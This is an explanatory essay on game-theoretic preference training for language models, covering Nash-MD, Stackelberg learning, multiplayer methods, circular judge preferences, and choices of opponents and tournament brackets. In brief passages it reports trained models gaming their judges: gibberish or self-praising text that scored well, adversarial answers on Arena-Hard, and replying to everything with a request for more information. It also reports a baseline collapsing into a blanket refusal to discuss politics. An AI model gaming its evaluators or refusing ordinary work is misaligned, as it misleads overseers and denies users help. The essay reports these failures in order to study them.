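Their experiments used simulated choices and robots, not language models. In the simplest experiment, three groups of simulated raters each had consistent preferences, but their combined votes formed a cycle over three options. Self-play came very close to the Nash mixture for a range of group sizes, while training with a reward model usually settled on a single option far from that mixture.

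The rotation was visible in an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers divided the plane around the robot into slices and defined preferences so that each end position lost to positions in the slice ahead of it. Within a slice, the position further from the centre won. During training, the robot's end position moved in full circles, so the average over training covered the slices while the current policy kept moving from one to the next.

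On ordinary control tasks, where the preferred run was the one with the higher true reward, self-play often matched or beat a continually updated reward model. When the researchers randomly reversed some of the verdicts, self-play kept up in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. Swamy and colleagues had expected this, because a reward model averages out errors across many comparisons and their method has no equivalent. The robot experiments reduced the problem by comparing each new run with a stored queue of 10 to 100 earlier ones. A language model can't share a queue across prompts, because an answer about trains can't be usefully compared with one about museums, so it needs fresh rollouts and comparisons for every prompt.

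### Nash-MD

A guarantee about the average policy is awkward for language models. To use the average, a developer would have to store every model from the run and pick one at random for each answer. Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the final policy converges by itself. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods.)

They first add a KL penalty for both players, which gives the game exactly one Nash policy. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model:

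$$\pi^{\text{mix}}_t(y)\propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\lambda}$$

The update starts from the blend and favours answers that beat it:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi^{\text{mix}}_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi^{\text{mix}}_t)\big)$$

In the theory, the reference model's weight in the blend is $\lambda=\eta\beta$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Take the policy that gives K 60 per cent of the time, an even reference model and $\lambda=0.25$. The blend gives K about 58 per cent of the time, so every update begins by pulling the policy back towards the reference, which damps the rotation. With a suitably shrinking step size, the KL divergence between the penalised Nash policy and the current one is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates. For $\beta=0.1$, this bound reaches 0.01 after about 80,000 updates, far more than a typical training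 run, though convergence may be faster in practice because the bound covers the worst case.

The language-model experiments used a policy-gradient version, which compares one answer from the policy with one from the blend and leaves $\lambda$ as a free setting. Models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, and PaLM 2 Large, a large language model, compared their summaries. The baseline, a model trained in the usual way with a reward model, beat the starting model in 99.0 per cent of comparisons.

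| Weight λ of the starting model in the opponent | Wins over the starting model | Wins over the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (starting model only) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The model with $\lambda=0.125$ beat all 13 others in the comparison, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Ranking the models only by wins over the starting model would instead put the reward-trained baseline first, by less than one point. Comparisons with a weak opponent can also obscure large differences between models. The model in the last row won 94.3 per cent of its comparisons with the starting model, which looks close to 99.0, but it lost to the baseline 85 per cent of the time.

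Munos and colleagues don't claim the experiment shows that their method is better. The baseline learned from a reward model and the others from a pairwise preference model, so the quality of the two models could explain a difference in results. They also didn't tune each method separately. The jump from 59.8 to 51.9 and back to 56.1 between neighbouring values of $\lambda$ suggests that differences of a few points mean little, but the decline at high $\lambda$ is too large and too regular to be noise.

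### How often do preferences run in circles?

If real preferences are rarely circular, much of this theory has little practical use. The human evidence these papers cite is old, chiefly Tversky's 1969 study of individuals and May's from 1954. Munos and colleagues consider it unsettled whether individuals have circular preferences.

A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose a third of people rank three plans K, L, M, another third rank them L, M, K, and the rest rank them M, K, L. Then two thirds prefer K to L, two thirds prefer L to M, and two thirds prefer M to K. If everyone's own preferences are consistent, the three majorities can't all be larger than two thirds, because any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences. If all three were 70 per cent, at least one person or judge would have to have circular preferences.

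In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) counted how often language-model judges gave inconsistent verdicts when comparing answers from three models, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0 per cent of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5 per cent when all three were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was between 21 and 23 per cent regardless of which models were compared.

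Noise alone can produce numbers like these. A judge that tosses a coin for each pair produces a circle in a quarter of all triples, only slightly more than GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The invented judge of the rail trip has no circular preferences, but if it judged each pair once, it would still produce a circle among plans A, B and C 19 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues found that position bias caused some but not all of the inconsistency. They found no circles in the overall win rates of 20 models.

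To separate noise from real structure, researchers have to ask the same question many times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) did this with seven open-weight models, varying the wording, order and labels. The models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives, with 50 of each. If each item has one hidden value and the judge adds independent noise, then whenever X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, X must beat Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The paper tested whether the models' choices met this condition.

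In nearly every case, the models broke this condition more than noise could explain, and the result held when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order constant. In one violation, the preferences formed a cycle. When choosing whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

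Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model mixes several consistent rankings, much as a group of people does, and such mixtures often predicted its choices better than a single ranking did. The findings have limited implications for training, because the test also counts cases like X, Y and Z, which contain no circle. The models also broke the condition on city populations, which have a correct order, so at least some of the inconsistency reflects ignorance rather than competing values. Finally, the models did not compare their own answers to a prompt, as a judge does in training.

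*Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats most circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as signs of unreliable verdicts and filters them out before training. It acknowledges that this can discard valid preferences when answers excel in different ways. A developer could distinguish noise from a real circle by repeating each comparison in the circle and averaging the verdicts, which should remove most of the noise but leave a real circle in place.

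The choice between a Nash solution and a reward-based one matters more in practice the further preferences depart from a single score. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove that the two solutions are nearly the same when the departure is small. The first step of a natural algorithm for the Nash policy is ordinary training on each answer's Borda score, which is its average preference over the reference model's answers. The second step adds the main correction for what a single score cannot express, and later steps change little.

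For each pair of answers, the part of the preference that average margins miss is the win probability minus one half, minus the difference between the two answers' average margins. In the worked examples, this part is at most 0.05 for the four travel plans, 0.16 for X, Y and Z, and 0.20 for the circle. With the rail trip's judge, there is therefore little reason to prefer a Nash method to a simple average win rate.

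### Objections to a mixed policy

Even when preferences are cyclic, a developer may not want the Nash policy. It can give the same user a different travel plan each time, for no reason the user can see. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object to this randomness where consistency and reliability matter. Koriyama and Liang add that preparing for the worst possible opponent is pessimistic, and it isn't clear that a model meant to help users should do so.

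Munos and colleagues see the mixture as a merit. When groups of nearly equal size disagree, a policy trained on a reward model gives the answer the slightly larger group prefers, and a tiny shift in numbers switches it to another answer. The Nash policy changes only slightly and still gives each group's preferred answer some of the time. This argument is persuasive for jokes or holiday ideas, where variety does no harm, but much less so for medical advice.

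Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) raise a separate problem in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*: an average win rate hides bad failures. An answer that beats every opponent 60 per cent of the time has the same average as one that always beats half of its opponents and beats the other half only 20 per cent of the time. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to poor results, and prove that a single model playing against itself can still find the equilibrium. In their experiments, safety improved without a statistically significant loss in the ordinary win rate.

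### Moving in turn

Pásztor and colleagues avoid the mixture by having the players move one after the other, as in the Stackelberg games of economics. A Leader answers first, then a Follower sees the answer and tries to beat it. The Leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on. Without a KL penalty, the Leader never needs to randomise.

Suppose that 40 per cent of people rank the plans K, L, M, 30 per cent rank them L, M, K and 30 per cent rank them M, K, L. K beats L 70 per cent of the time, L beats M 70 per cent of the time and M beats K 60 per cent of the time. The Nash policy outputs K 40 per cent of the time, M 40 per cent and L 20 per cent. The Leader always outputs K, because K's worst defeat is the mildest of the three, and the Follower responds with M, which beats K.

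The Follower is also useful to someone who rejects the first answer. The Nash policy can repeat a plan, so with three equal groups, a user who asks it for two plans sees their favourite 56 per cent of the time, and one who asks for three sees it 70 per cent of the time. A Leader and Follower go through the cycle of plans without repeating any, which raises these chances to 67 and 100 per cent.

In the experiments, one language model played both roles and was given the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" when it played the Follower. The researchers trained it on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated conversations, using five learned scorers for qualities such as correctness and brevity. Each scorer voted on which answer was better. The votes formed cycles among 20 answers on 57 per cent of prompts, but this is weak evidence about human preferences. Twenty answers contain 1,140 triples, so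 even rare inconsistencies show up somewhere, and four of the five scorers agreed with the human ratings only 59 to 65 per cent of the time.

The results against Nash-MD depended on the size of the model:

| Model size | Leader's wins over Nash-MD | Follower's wins over Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% |

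The Follower needs two rounds of writing, so at the larger sizes the method took twice the effort per answer to perform equally well. Pásztor and colleagues note that the Leader was still improving when they stopped the largest run. The smallest Leader beat a reward-trained model 61 per cent of the time, but that baseline had collapsed into repeating one refusal to discuss politics. The method itself also failed with one setting, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model won 85 per cent of its comparisons with the model it started from by replying to everything with a short request for more information.

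They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model for general chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of pairwise comparisons, its win rate, corrected for length, rose from 8.8 per cent to 35.0 for the Leader and 44.6 for the Follower. But the Follower's accuracy at following checkable instructions fell from 67.5 to 61.9 per cent, while the Leader's rose to 71.7.

### Convergence without a penalty

The KL penalty that steadies Nash-MD also moves its target, as the 56 to 44 split between X and Y showed. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study an algorithm that needs no penalty, called optimistic multiplicative weights update. It keeps a base policy $\hat\pi_t$ and takes a trial step before each real one:

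$$\pi_t(y)\propto\hat\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_{t-1})},\qquad \hat\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\hat\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

The real step starts again from the base policy but uses win rates against the trial policy. The update therefore responds to where the opponent is heading, which counteracts the rotation. In a test on a three-answer circle, the policy started close to a single answer, oscillated at first, and then approached the even mix. Chen and colleagues prove that after such an initial phase, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update, and that the final policy itself converges to a Nash policy of the original game.

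The proof requires a Nash policy that gives every possible answer some probability. The circle has one, but the example with X, Y and Z does not, because its only Nash policy is to always give X. Language models almost certainly don't meet the condition either, because every possible answer, including gibberish, would have to win exactly half its comparisons with that policy.

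## Choosing the opponents

During training, every opponent is an actual answer that some model has to write and the judge has to read. The developer can take opponents from the rollout's own group, prepare one in advance, or generate them with earlier versions of the policy or with other models. For a group of eight rollouts, the costs are as follows:

| Opponent | Comparisons per prompt | Extra answers to generate |
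|---|---|---|
| Every other rollout in the group | 28 | None |
| One random rollout from the group | 7 | None |
| The policy's most probable answer, as one of the eight | 7 | None |
| A fixed reference answer | 8 | One, before training |
| An earlier version of the policy | 8 per version | One per version, unless stored |
| Another model | 8 per model | One per model, before training |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

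### The whole group

When every rollout is compared with every other, a rollout's win rate estimates how well it does against the current policy. The opponents improve along with the policy, so they never become too weak. The real signal fades as the rollouts become alike, but win-or-lose verdicts can hide this. Comparing the four travel plans in pairs produces six wins, which can't be split equally four ways, so some plan comes out ahead even if all four are equally good.

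Comparisons within the group also can't reveal a fault that all its members share. If all four plans miss the last train home, every comparison depends on other differences between them. A fixed reference plan that catches the train might beat all four, but GRPO would subtract the group's mean and the advantages would still be zero, though the developer would at least see the low win rate.

The main drawback of training on win rates within the whole group is the time it takes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), it took about six times as long as training with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. The resulting policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark judged by a language model, by learning to write adversarial answers. A policy trained with a pointwise judge did the same, so the choice of opponents probably did not cause this behaviour.

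### One anchor for the group

Picking one rollout as the anchor and comparing the others only with that requires fewer comparisons. With yes-or-no verdicts, the choice of anchor matters a lot. Assume the verdicts are independent. If D is the anchor, A, B and C beat it with probabilities of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, so all three win with probability 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.65 ≈ 0.41. If A is the anchor, all three others lose with probability 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.45. In both cases the three rollouts receive the same reward, so the rewards don't distinguish between them.

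| Anchor | All three others win | All three others lose | No contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| B | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| C | 17% | 6% | 23% |
| D | 41% | 1% | 43% |

A middling anchor works best, but the developer doesn't know which plan is middling before comparing them. A random anchor leaves no contrast between the other plans 33 per cent of the time. If the anchor also receives a reward, a group in which every plan beats the anchor D still shows that D is poor, but not how A, B and C rank.

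Even when the verdicts differ, comparing each rollout with an anchor ranks the other rollouts only indirectly. With A as the anchor, B ranks above D 26 per cent of the time, ranks below it 11 per cent and ties with it otherwise. A direct comparison would put B ahead 75 per cent of the time.

### Writing-Zero's random anchor

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used a random anchor to train models for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. Their algorithm, bootstrapped relative policy optimisation, processes each prompt in six steps:

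1. The policy samples a group of rollouts, for example 16.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the anchor.
3. For each rollout, a pairwise judge reads it alongside the anchor, writes criteria suited to the pair, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10.
4. A rollout that outscores the anchor earns +1, and any other earns −1. If the judge votes more than once, the rollout must win every vote.
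5. The algorithm drops the prompt from the batch if the rewards are too one-sided, meaning that $|\sum_i R_i|/G > 0.6$.
6. Otherwise the rewards serve directly as the advantages. The algorithm doesn't subtract the group's mean or divide by the standard deviation.

The last step relies on the random choice of anchor. Two independent rollouts from the same policy are equally likely to beat each other, so the rewards average about zero over many groups, though not necessarily within a single group. If D is the anchor and A, B and C all beat it, the update makes all three more likely by the same amount. The filter in step 5 removes such groups only if they have at least six rollouts, so it would keep this group of four.

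Under the formula, the anchor receives −1 because it can't outscore itself. Every rollout has the same chance of being picked as the anchor, though the penalty can seem unfair to a good one. Before filtering, the four travel plans would receive average advantages of +0.15, −0.15, −0.38 and −0.63, which ranks them correctly.

As a side effect, the filter discards more prompts when the judge can clearly tell the rollouts apart. In a group of 16, it drops the prompt if 13 or more rollouts beat the anchor, or if three or fewer do. If the judge ranked the rollouts perfectly, this would happen whenever the anchor came from the top four or the bottom three, which is 44 per cent of the time, compared with only 2 per cent if the judge chose winners at random. Picking a second anchor for each discarded prompt would take at most 15 more comparisons, still far fewer than the 120 needed for all pairs.

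Jia, Yang and colleagues trained two models this way. Writing-Zero started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no fine-tuning on example answers, and Writing-R1 started from a fine-tuned model of their own. For comparison, they trained the same starting models with GRPO and a conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single score.

| Model | WritingBench (public) | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
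| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| … trained with the reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| … trained with a random anchor (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| … trained with the reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| … trained with a random anchor (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests give conflicting results. Jia, Yang and colleagues trust their own more, because the model that scored 8.87 had begun to write gibberish during training and WritingBench apparently failed to penalise it. That model's answers were also 45 per cent longer than Writing-Zero's and contained about seven times as much text explaining their own merits. But the in-house test isn't neutral either, because its scores come from another reward model, which the researchers trained on human preferences for answers to the same 211 requests.

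People also compared Writing-R1 with other models on 166 requests. They preferred it to its starting model 47 times and preferred the starting model 13 times, with 106 ties, a clear improvement. Against the model trained with the reward model, it won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties. If the two models were equally likely to win, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly one time in five.

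The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the random anchor, because the judge and the algorithm changed together. The pairwise judge was less accurate than the reward model. On two in-house collections of writing pairs, it agreed with human preferences 57.5 and 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 and 62.8 per cent for the reward model. If the in-house test is right, a judge that is harder to exploit may be more useful during training than one that scores better on a fixed set of pairs.

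*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, replaces the rewards of +1 and −1 with a graded score against the anchor, so that rollouts can receive different rewards even if they all beat it.

### One pivot or all pairs

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) directly compared using a random anchor, which they call a pivot, with judging all pairs. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,000 ordinary chat requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, with eight rollouts per request. The same model served as the judge. The judge read two rollouts at a time, in both orders, and gave each a score from 0 to 10. A rollout's reward was the average of its scores.

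| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | ArenaHard 2.0, hard prompts | ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise scores | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| One pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

Comparing all pairs gave the best results on every measure here, but took four times as many comparisons as using a pivot. The difference is clearest on the hard prompts, where training with a pivot did not improve on the starting model. On creative writing, the margins of error overlap. Judging the rollouts in sets of three raised the result on hard prompts to 10.1, but lowered the other two results to 42.0 and 13.1.

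The groups without contrast can't explain much of the pivot's weakness, because the judge gave graded scores. The number of scores per rollout probably matters more. Each rollout's reward averages 14 scores under all pairs, but most rollouts in the pivot version have only two. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the variety of opponents or the additional judging helped. Using all 56 calls for repeated comparisons with one pivot would help separate the two explanations.

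### The greedy answer as anchor

The policy can also write the anchor by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested this in ArenaRL, sampling the other seven rollouts as usual. The anchor then no longer depends on chance. But a greedy answer isn't typical of what the policy writes when it samples, so beating it is a slightly different goal from beating the policy's typical answers. If greedy answers are usually better than sampled ones, most rollouts will lose, as they do when plan A is the anchor. Graded scores reduce this problem, and Zhang and colleagues used them to rank the rollouts. They still found that the method separates rollouts poorly, and their final algorithm uses it only to seed a knockout tournament.

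On the travel-planning benchmark, the model's average win rate against a set of reference answers was 16.4 per cent before reinforcement learning. It rose to 27.8 per cent after training with the greedy anchor and 32.9 per cent after training with all pairs. Nearly all of the difference between the two methods comes from one of the five kinds of task, searching for nearby places, where the greedy anchor reached 41.3 per cent and all pairs reached 66.3 per cent. On the other four, the greedy anchor averaged 24.4 per cent and all pairs 24.5 per cent. Each kind of task has only 50 test requests, so the evidence against the greedy anchor is weaker than it appears from the overall averages.

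### A fixed reference answer

The developer can instead compare every rollout with an answer that a person or a strong model wrote in advance. Since this opponent never changes, the win rate shows whether the policy is improving. But the policy eventually outgrows it. If every rollout beats the reference with the same probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rollouts receive the same verdict is $p^G+(1-p)^G$:

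| Chance of beating the reference | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast in a group of 8 | 1% | 10% | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| No contrast in a group of 16 | 0% | 1% | 19% | 44% | 85% |

A reference that is too good causes the same problem at the start of training, when nearly every rollout loses.

The remaining contrast between answers is also less informative when both are much stronger than the reference. If two answers differ by one point in Bradley–Terry strength and the weaker is as strong as the reference, they win 50 and 73 per cent of their comparisons with it, respectively. If the weaker answer is instead four points stronger than the reference, they win 98.2 and 99.3 per cent, and telling them apart with the same confidence takes about twenty times as many comparisons.

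This is consistent with Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment, in which the model trained only against its starting point lost heavily to the reward-trained baseline.

A single reference can also favour the wrong answer if preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example with X, Y and Z, Y has the highest win rate when Z is the reference, but X does when Y is the reference.

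### Earlier versions and other models

Comparisons with an earlier version of the policy also become less informative as the policy improves, but the developer can restore the signal by switching to a newer version. Reusing stored answers avoids generating new ones, but they quickly become outdated. Jia, Yang and colleagues considered using the best answer from an earlier group as the anchor but decided against it, because the policy improved so much that the old answer soon became too weak. They give no figures for this.

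Old versions are more useful when preferences are cyclic. If the policy has moved from plan K to plan M because M beats K, its own group may contain only M. A mixture of old versions still contains K, so switching to L, which beats M but loses to K, brings losses as well as wins.

Other models can provide opponents of many strengths and styles. The developer can keep the contests close by switching to stronger models as the policy improves, but must run those models or pay for access to them. The policy learns to exploit these opponents' particular weaknesses, which may not matter to its future users. The judge's style preferences also matter more with these opponents. If the judge marks down one opponent's style, even a mediocre rollout will beat that opponent, so the win will be weak evidence of the rollout's quality.

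### Multiplayer Nash preference optimisation

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that training against a single opponent makes a policy oscillate and explore too little. They extend the two-player game to $n$ players, each of them a policy. Player $i$ maximises

$$J(\pi_i,\{\pi_j\}_{j\neq i})=\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^i\succ\{y^j\}_{j\neq i}\mid x)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

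The first term is the probability that the judge picks player $i$'s answer out of all $n$ answers, which is $1/n$ if the players are identical. The second is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. If answers have hidden strengths $R$, the Plackett–Luce model gives this probability as $e^{R(y^i)}/\sum_j e^{R(y^j)}$, which for two players is the Bradley–Terry formula. The players are in equilibrium when none can gain by changing only its own policy.

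To approach the equilibrium, each player makes a multiplicative update:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y)\propto\Big(\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}\exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P(y\succ\pi_j^{(t)})\Big)$$

The first factor is the geometric mean of the opponents' policies. If two opponents give an answer probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the player starts from 0.2 before rescaling. The second factor gives more weight to answers with higher average win rates against the opponents. The update doesn't quite match the objective, because it uses pairwise win rates instead of the chance of being picked from the whole set. It also has no KL penalty, so the reference model only provides a starting point.

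Wu and colleagues state that the average of the policies over $T$ updates approaches a Nash policy, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. But if all players start from the same policy and share the same preferences, they remain identical. The geometric mean of identical policies is that policy, and the average of identical win rates is that win rate, so the update becomes

$$\pi^{(t+1)}(y)\propto\pi^{(t)}(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi^{(t)})}$$

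for any number of players. This is ordinary two-player self-play. Extra players make a difference only if they are different policies.

**Past policies as players.** The practical version, TD-MNPO, uses earlier versions of the policy as the other players. In each iteration, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt and the judge picks a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Let $g(\pi)=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ measure how strongly a policy $\pi$ favours the winner. Training then minimises the distance, for example the squared difference, between a target gap and

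$$g(\pi)-\lambda_0\,g(\pi_t)-\lambda_1\,g(\pi_{t-1})-\dots-\lambda_{n-2}\,g(\pi_{t-n+2}).$$

The new policy should favour the winner more strongly than a weighted set of past policies did, by the target gap. The weights $\lambda_j$ determine how much each past policy counts.

Suppose the current policy makes the winner 1.5 times as likely as the loser, the previous version made them equally likely, and the target gap is 0.5. If only the current policy counts, the new one should make the winner 2.5 times as likely as the loser. If the current policy has a weight of two thirds and the previous one a weight of one third, the new policy should make the winner 2.2 times as likely. Including the older policy makes the change smaller, much as blending with the reference model does in Nash-MD.

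Both answers the judge reads come from the current policy, never from the past policies, so the opponent still counts as the policy's own group in the table at the start of this section. Wu and colleagues recover several existing methods from the same formula by choosing different weights and distances. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and has the reference model as its only opponent.

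**Different reward models.** In a further version, HT-MNPO, several policies train side by side, each with its own reward model. One could reward helpfulness and another brevity, for example. Most of the theory no longer applies, because one player's gain need not be another's loss. The guarantees that all players have the same Nash policy and that the average policy converges both require a single source of preferences. Wu and colleagues can still measure how much each player would gain by changing only its own policy, but nothing ensures that training reduces this gain to zero.

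Even with shared preferences, the convergence result gives little information about the trained models. It applies to the average policy, whereas TD-MNPO returns the last policy, and the experiments ran for only three iterations. At $T=3$, $1/\sqrt{T}$ is 0.58, which is too loose to be useful for win rates between 0 and 1.

Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model with 9 billion parameters, on about 60,000 prompts and used GPT-5-mini to judge the results. The strongest earlier method in their comparison was INPO, a Nash method whose opponents are the current policy and the reference model.

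| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2 | 45.0 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 | 6.87 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.3 | 52.3 | 7.03 |
| HT-MNPO, three policies | 56.0–59.6 | 50.3–51.2 | 7.07–7.52 |

TD-MNPO's lead over INPO is small on two of the benchmarks and about four points on Arena-Hard. Its average on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and following instructions rose from 70.3 to 71.1, but nine tenths of the rise came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. TD-MNPO was the only single-judge method to score above zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, solving one of the 30 problems (3.33 per cent).

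The TD-MNPO runs used a reward model called ArmoRM to score each answer, and treated the higher-scoring answer as better. Preferences based on such scores can't be circular, so the gains can't come from handling circular preferences better, although this is a main argument for the method.

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of players in TD-MNPO. The AlpacaEval score was 53.3 with one player (no past policies), 54.3 with two, 57.3 with three and 57.4 with four. The small gain from the fourth player is unsurprising, since it can join only in the third and final iteration. More players also mean more weights to tune, and the researchers tried six values for each history weight. INPO, which by their count also has three players, scored 56.1, so the choice of players matters as well as their number.

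Moving from two policies to three raised the scores by 1.8 to 3.9 points, depending on the judge. The three-policy setup also trains an additional model and uses another reward model, so part of the gain may come from the extra source of preferences. Wu and colleagues also give a formula for using unrelated models as players. They show that it is a form of distillation, or learning to imitate several teachers, but report no results for it.

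### Do more opponents make the gradient less noisy?

Wu and colleagues say in their introduction that a larger population reduces the variance of the gradient, but they don't measure the reduction. Plan B provides a simple check for rewards that come from actual comparisons. It beats A, C and D with probabilities of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.75. A single yes-or-no verdict against one of the three, chosen at random, has a variance of 0.246. If B meets each of them once, its average result has a variance of 0.069.

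Most of this reduction comes from having three verdicts instead of one. Three verdicts against opponents drawn at random, with repeats allowed, would lower the variance to 0.082. Requiring the three opponents to be different accounts for the rest of the reduction.

TD-MNPO gets neither benefit, because each pair of answers receives one verdict regardless of the number of players. The past policies change only how far the update should move. With a constant target gap and the current policy as the only opponent, every pair starts an iteration equally far from its target. When older policies are added as opponents, each pair's distance depends on how much the policy has already changed the relative probability of its two answers. This could raise or lower the variance of the gradient.

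The only related measurement is the spread of benchmark scores over three runs. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.09 points for the multiplayer method and 0.06 for INPO. With an older GPT-4 model as the judge, it was 1.58 for the multiplayer method and 0.95 for INPO. These figures do not support the claim, although three runs are few and the spread of final scores is only an indirect sign of noise in the gradient.

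## Which comparisons to run: round robins, brackets and Swiss rounds

When rollouts compete within their own group, the developer has to choose which pairs the judge compares. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, and on agent tasks the judge has to read two long records of reasoning and tool calls for each pair. The fourth premise is that a match schedule with far fewer pairs gives nearly the same training signal. Zhang and colleagues tested this in ArenaRL by training the same model with five schedules.

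### Five schedules and their costs

A round robin compares every rollout with every other and ranks them by their share of wins. Anchor ranking, the alternative that takes the least compute, compares the other rollouts only with the greedily decoded one.

Swiss rounds come from chess. Each round pairs rollouts with the same win-loss record, and no rollout is eliminated. With eight rollouts, three rounds normally leave one rollout with three wins, three with two, three with one and one with none. Zhang and colleagues break ties using the Buchholz score, which is the total number of wins a rollout's opponents achieved.

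A rollout drops out after one defeat in single elimination, or a knockout, and after two in double elimination, where the first defeat moves it to a second bracket. With eight rollouts, seven must lose twice, so double elimination takes 14 matches, or 15 if the winner loses once. Zhang and colleagues drew the pairs for double elimination at random. For single elimination, they first ran the anchor ranking and used it to seed the bracket.

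| Schedule | Comparisons for N rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor ranking | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| Swiss rounds | (N/2) log₂ N | 12 | 32 | 192 |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 126 |
| Seeded single elimination | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 126 |
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |

Judging each pair in both orders, as Zhang and colleagues do, doubles the number of judgements in every case. The number of comparisons saved is modest for small groups and grows quickly with group size.

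The时间 a tournament takes depends on how many comparisons can run in parallel, as well as on how many there are. With enough hardware, a judge can compare all 28 pairs in a round robin of eight rollouts at the same time. The seeded bracket for eight rollouts has four stages (the seeding and three rounds), and each has to finish before the next can start.

### A seeded bracket of eight

The seeded bracket works as follows:

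1. The policy writes one rollout greedily and samples seven more.
2. The judge compares the greedy rollout with each of the seven and scores both sides. The greedy rollout's own score is its average over the seven comparisons. Sorting the eight scores gives the seeds, from 1 (best) to 8.
3. In the first round, seed 1 meets seed 8, 2 meets 7, 3 meets 6 and 4 meets 5.
4. In the semi-finals, the winner of 1 against 8 meets the winner of 3 against 6, and the winner of 2 against 7 meets the winner of 4 against 5.
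5. The two remaining rollouts play the final.
6. The winner ranks first and the losing finalist second. The losing semi-finalists take third and fourth place and the first-round losers take fifth to eighth. Within each of these two sets, the total of a rollout's scores so far decides the order.

The seeding takes seven comparisons and the bracket takes another seven (four, two and one), for a total of 14, compared with 28 for a round robin. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these to 28 and 56 calls to the judge.

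Half of the comparisons therefore serve to seed the bracket. Seeding is meant to keep the best rollouts apart in the early rounds, since two strong rollouts that meet early can't both advance. Seeds 1 and 2 can meet only in the final. The published pseudocode slightly weakens this advantage because it advances the lower seed when a first-round match is tied.

### What a bracket loses

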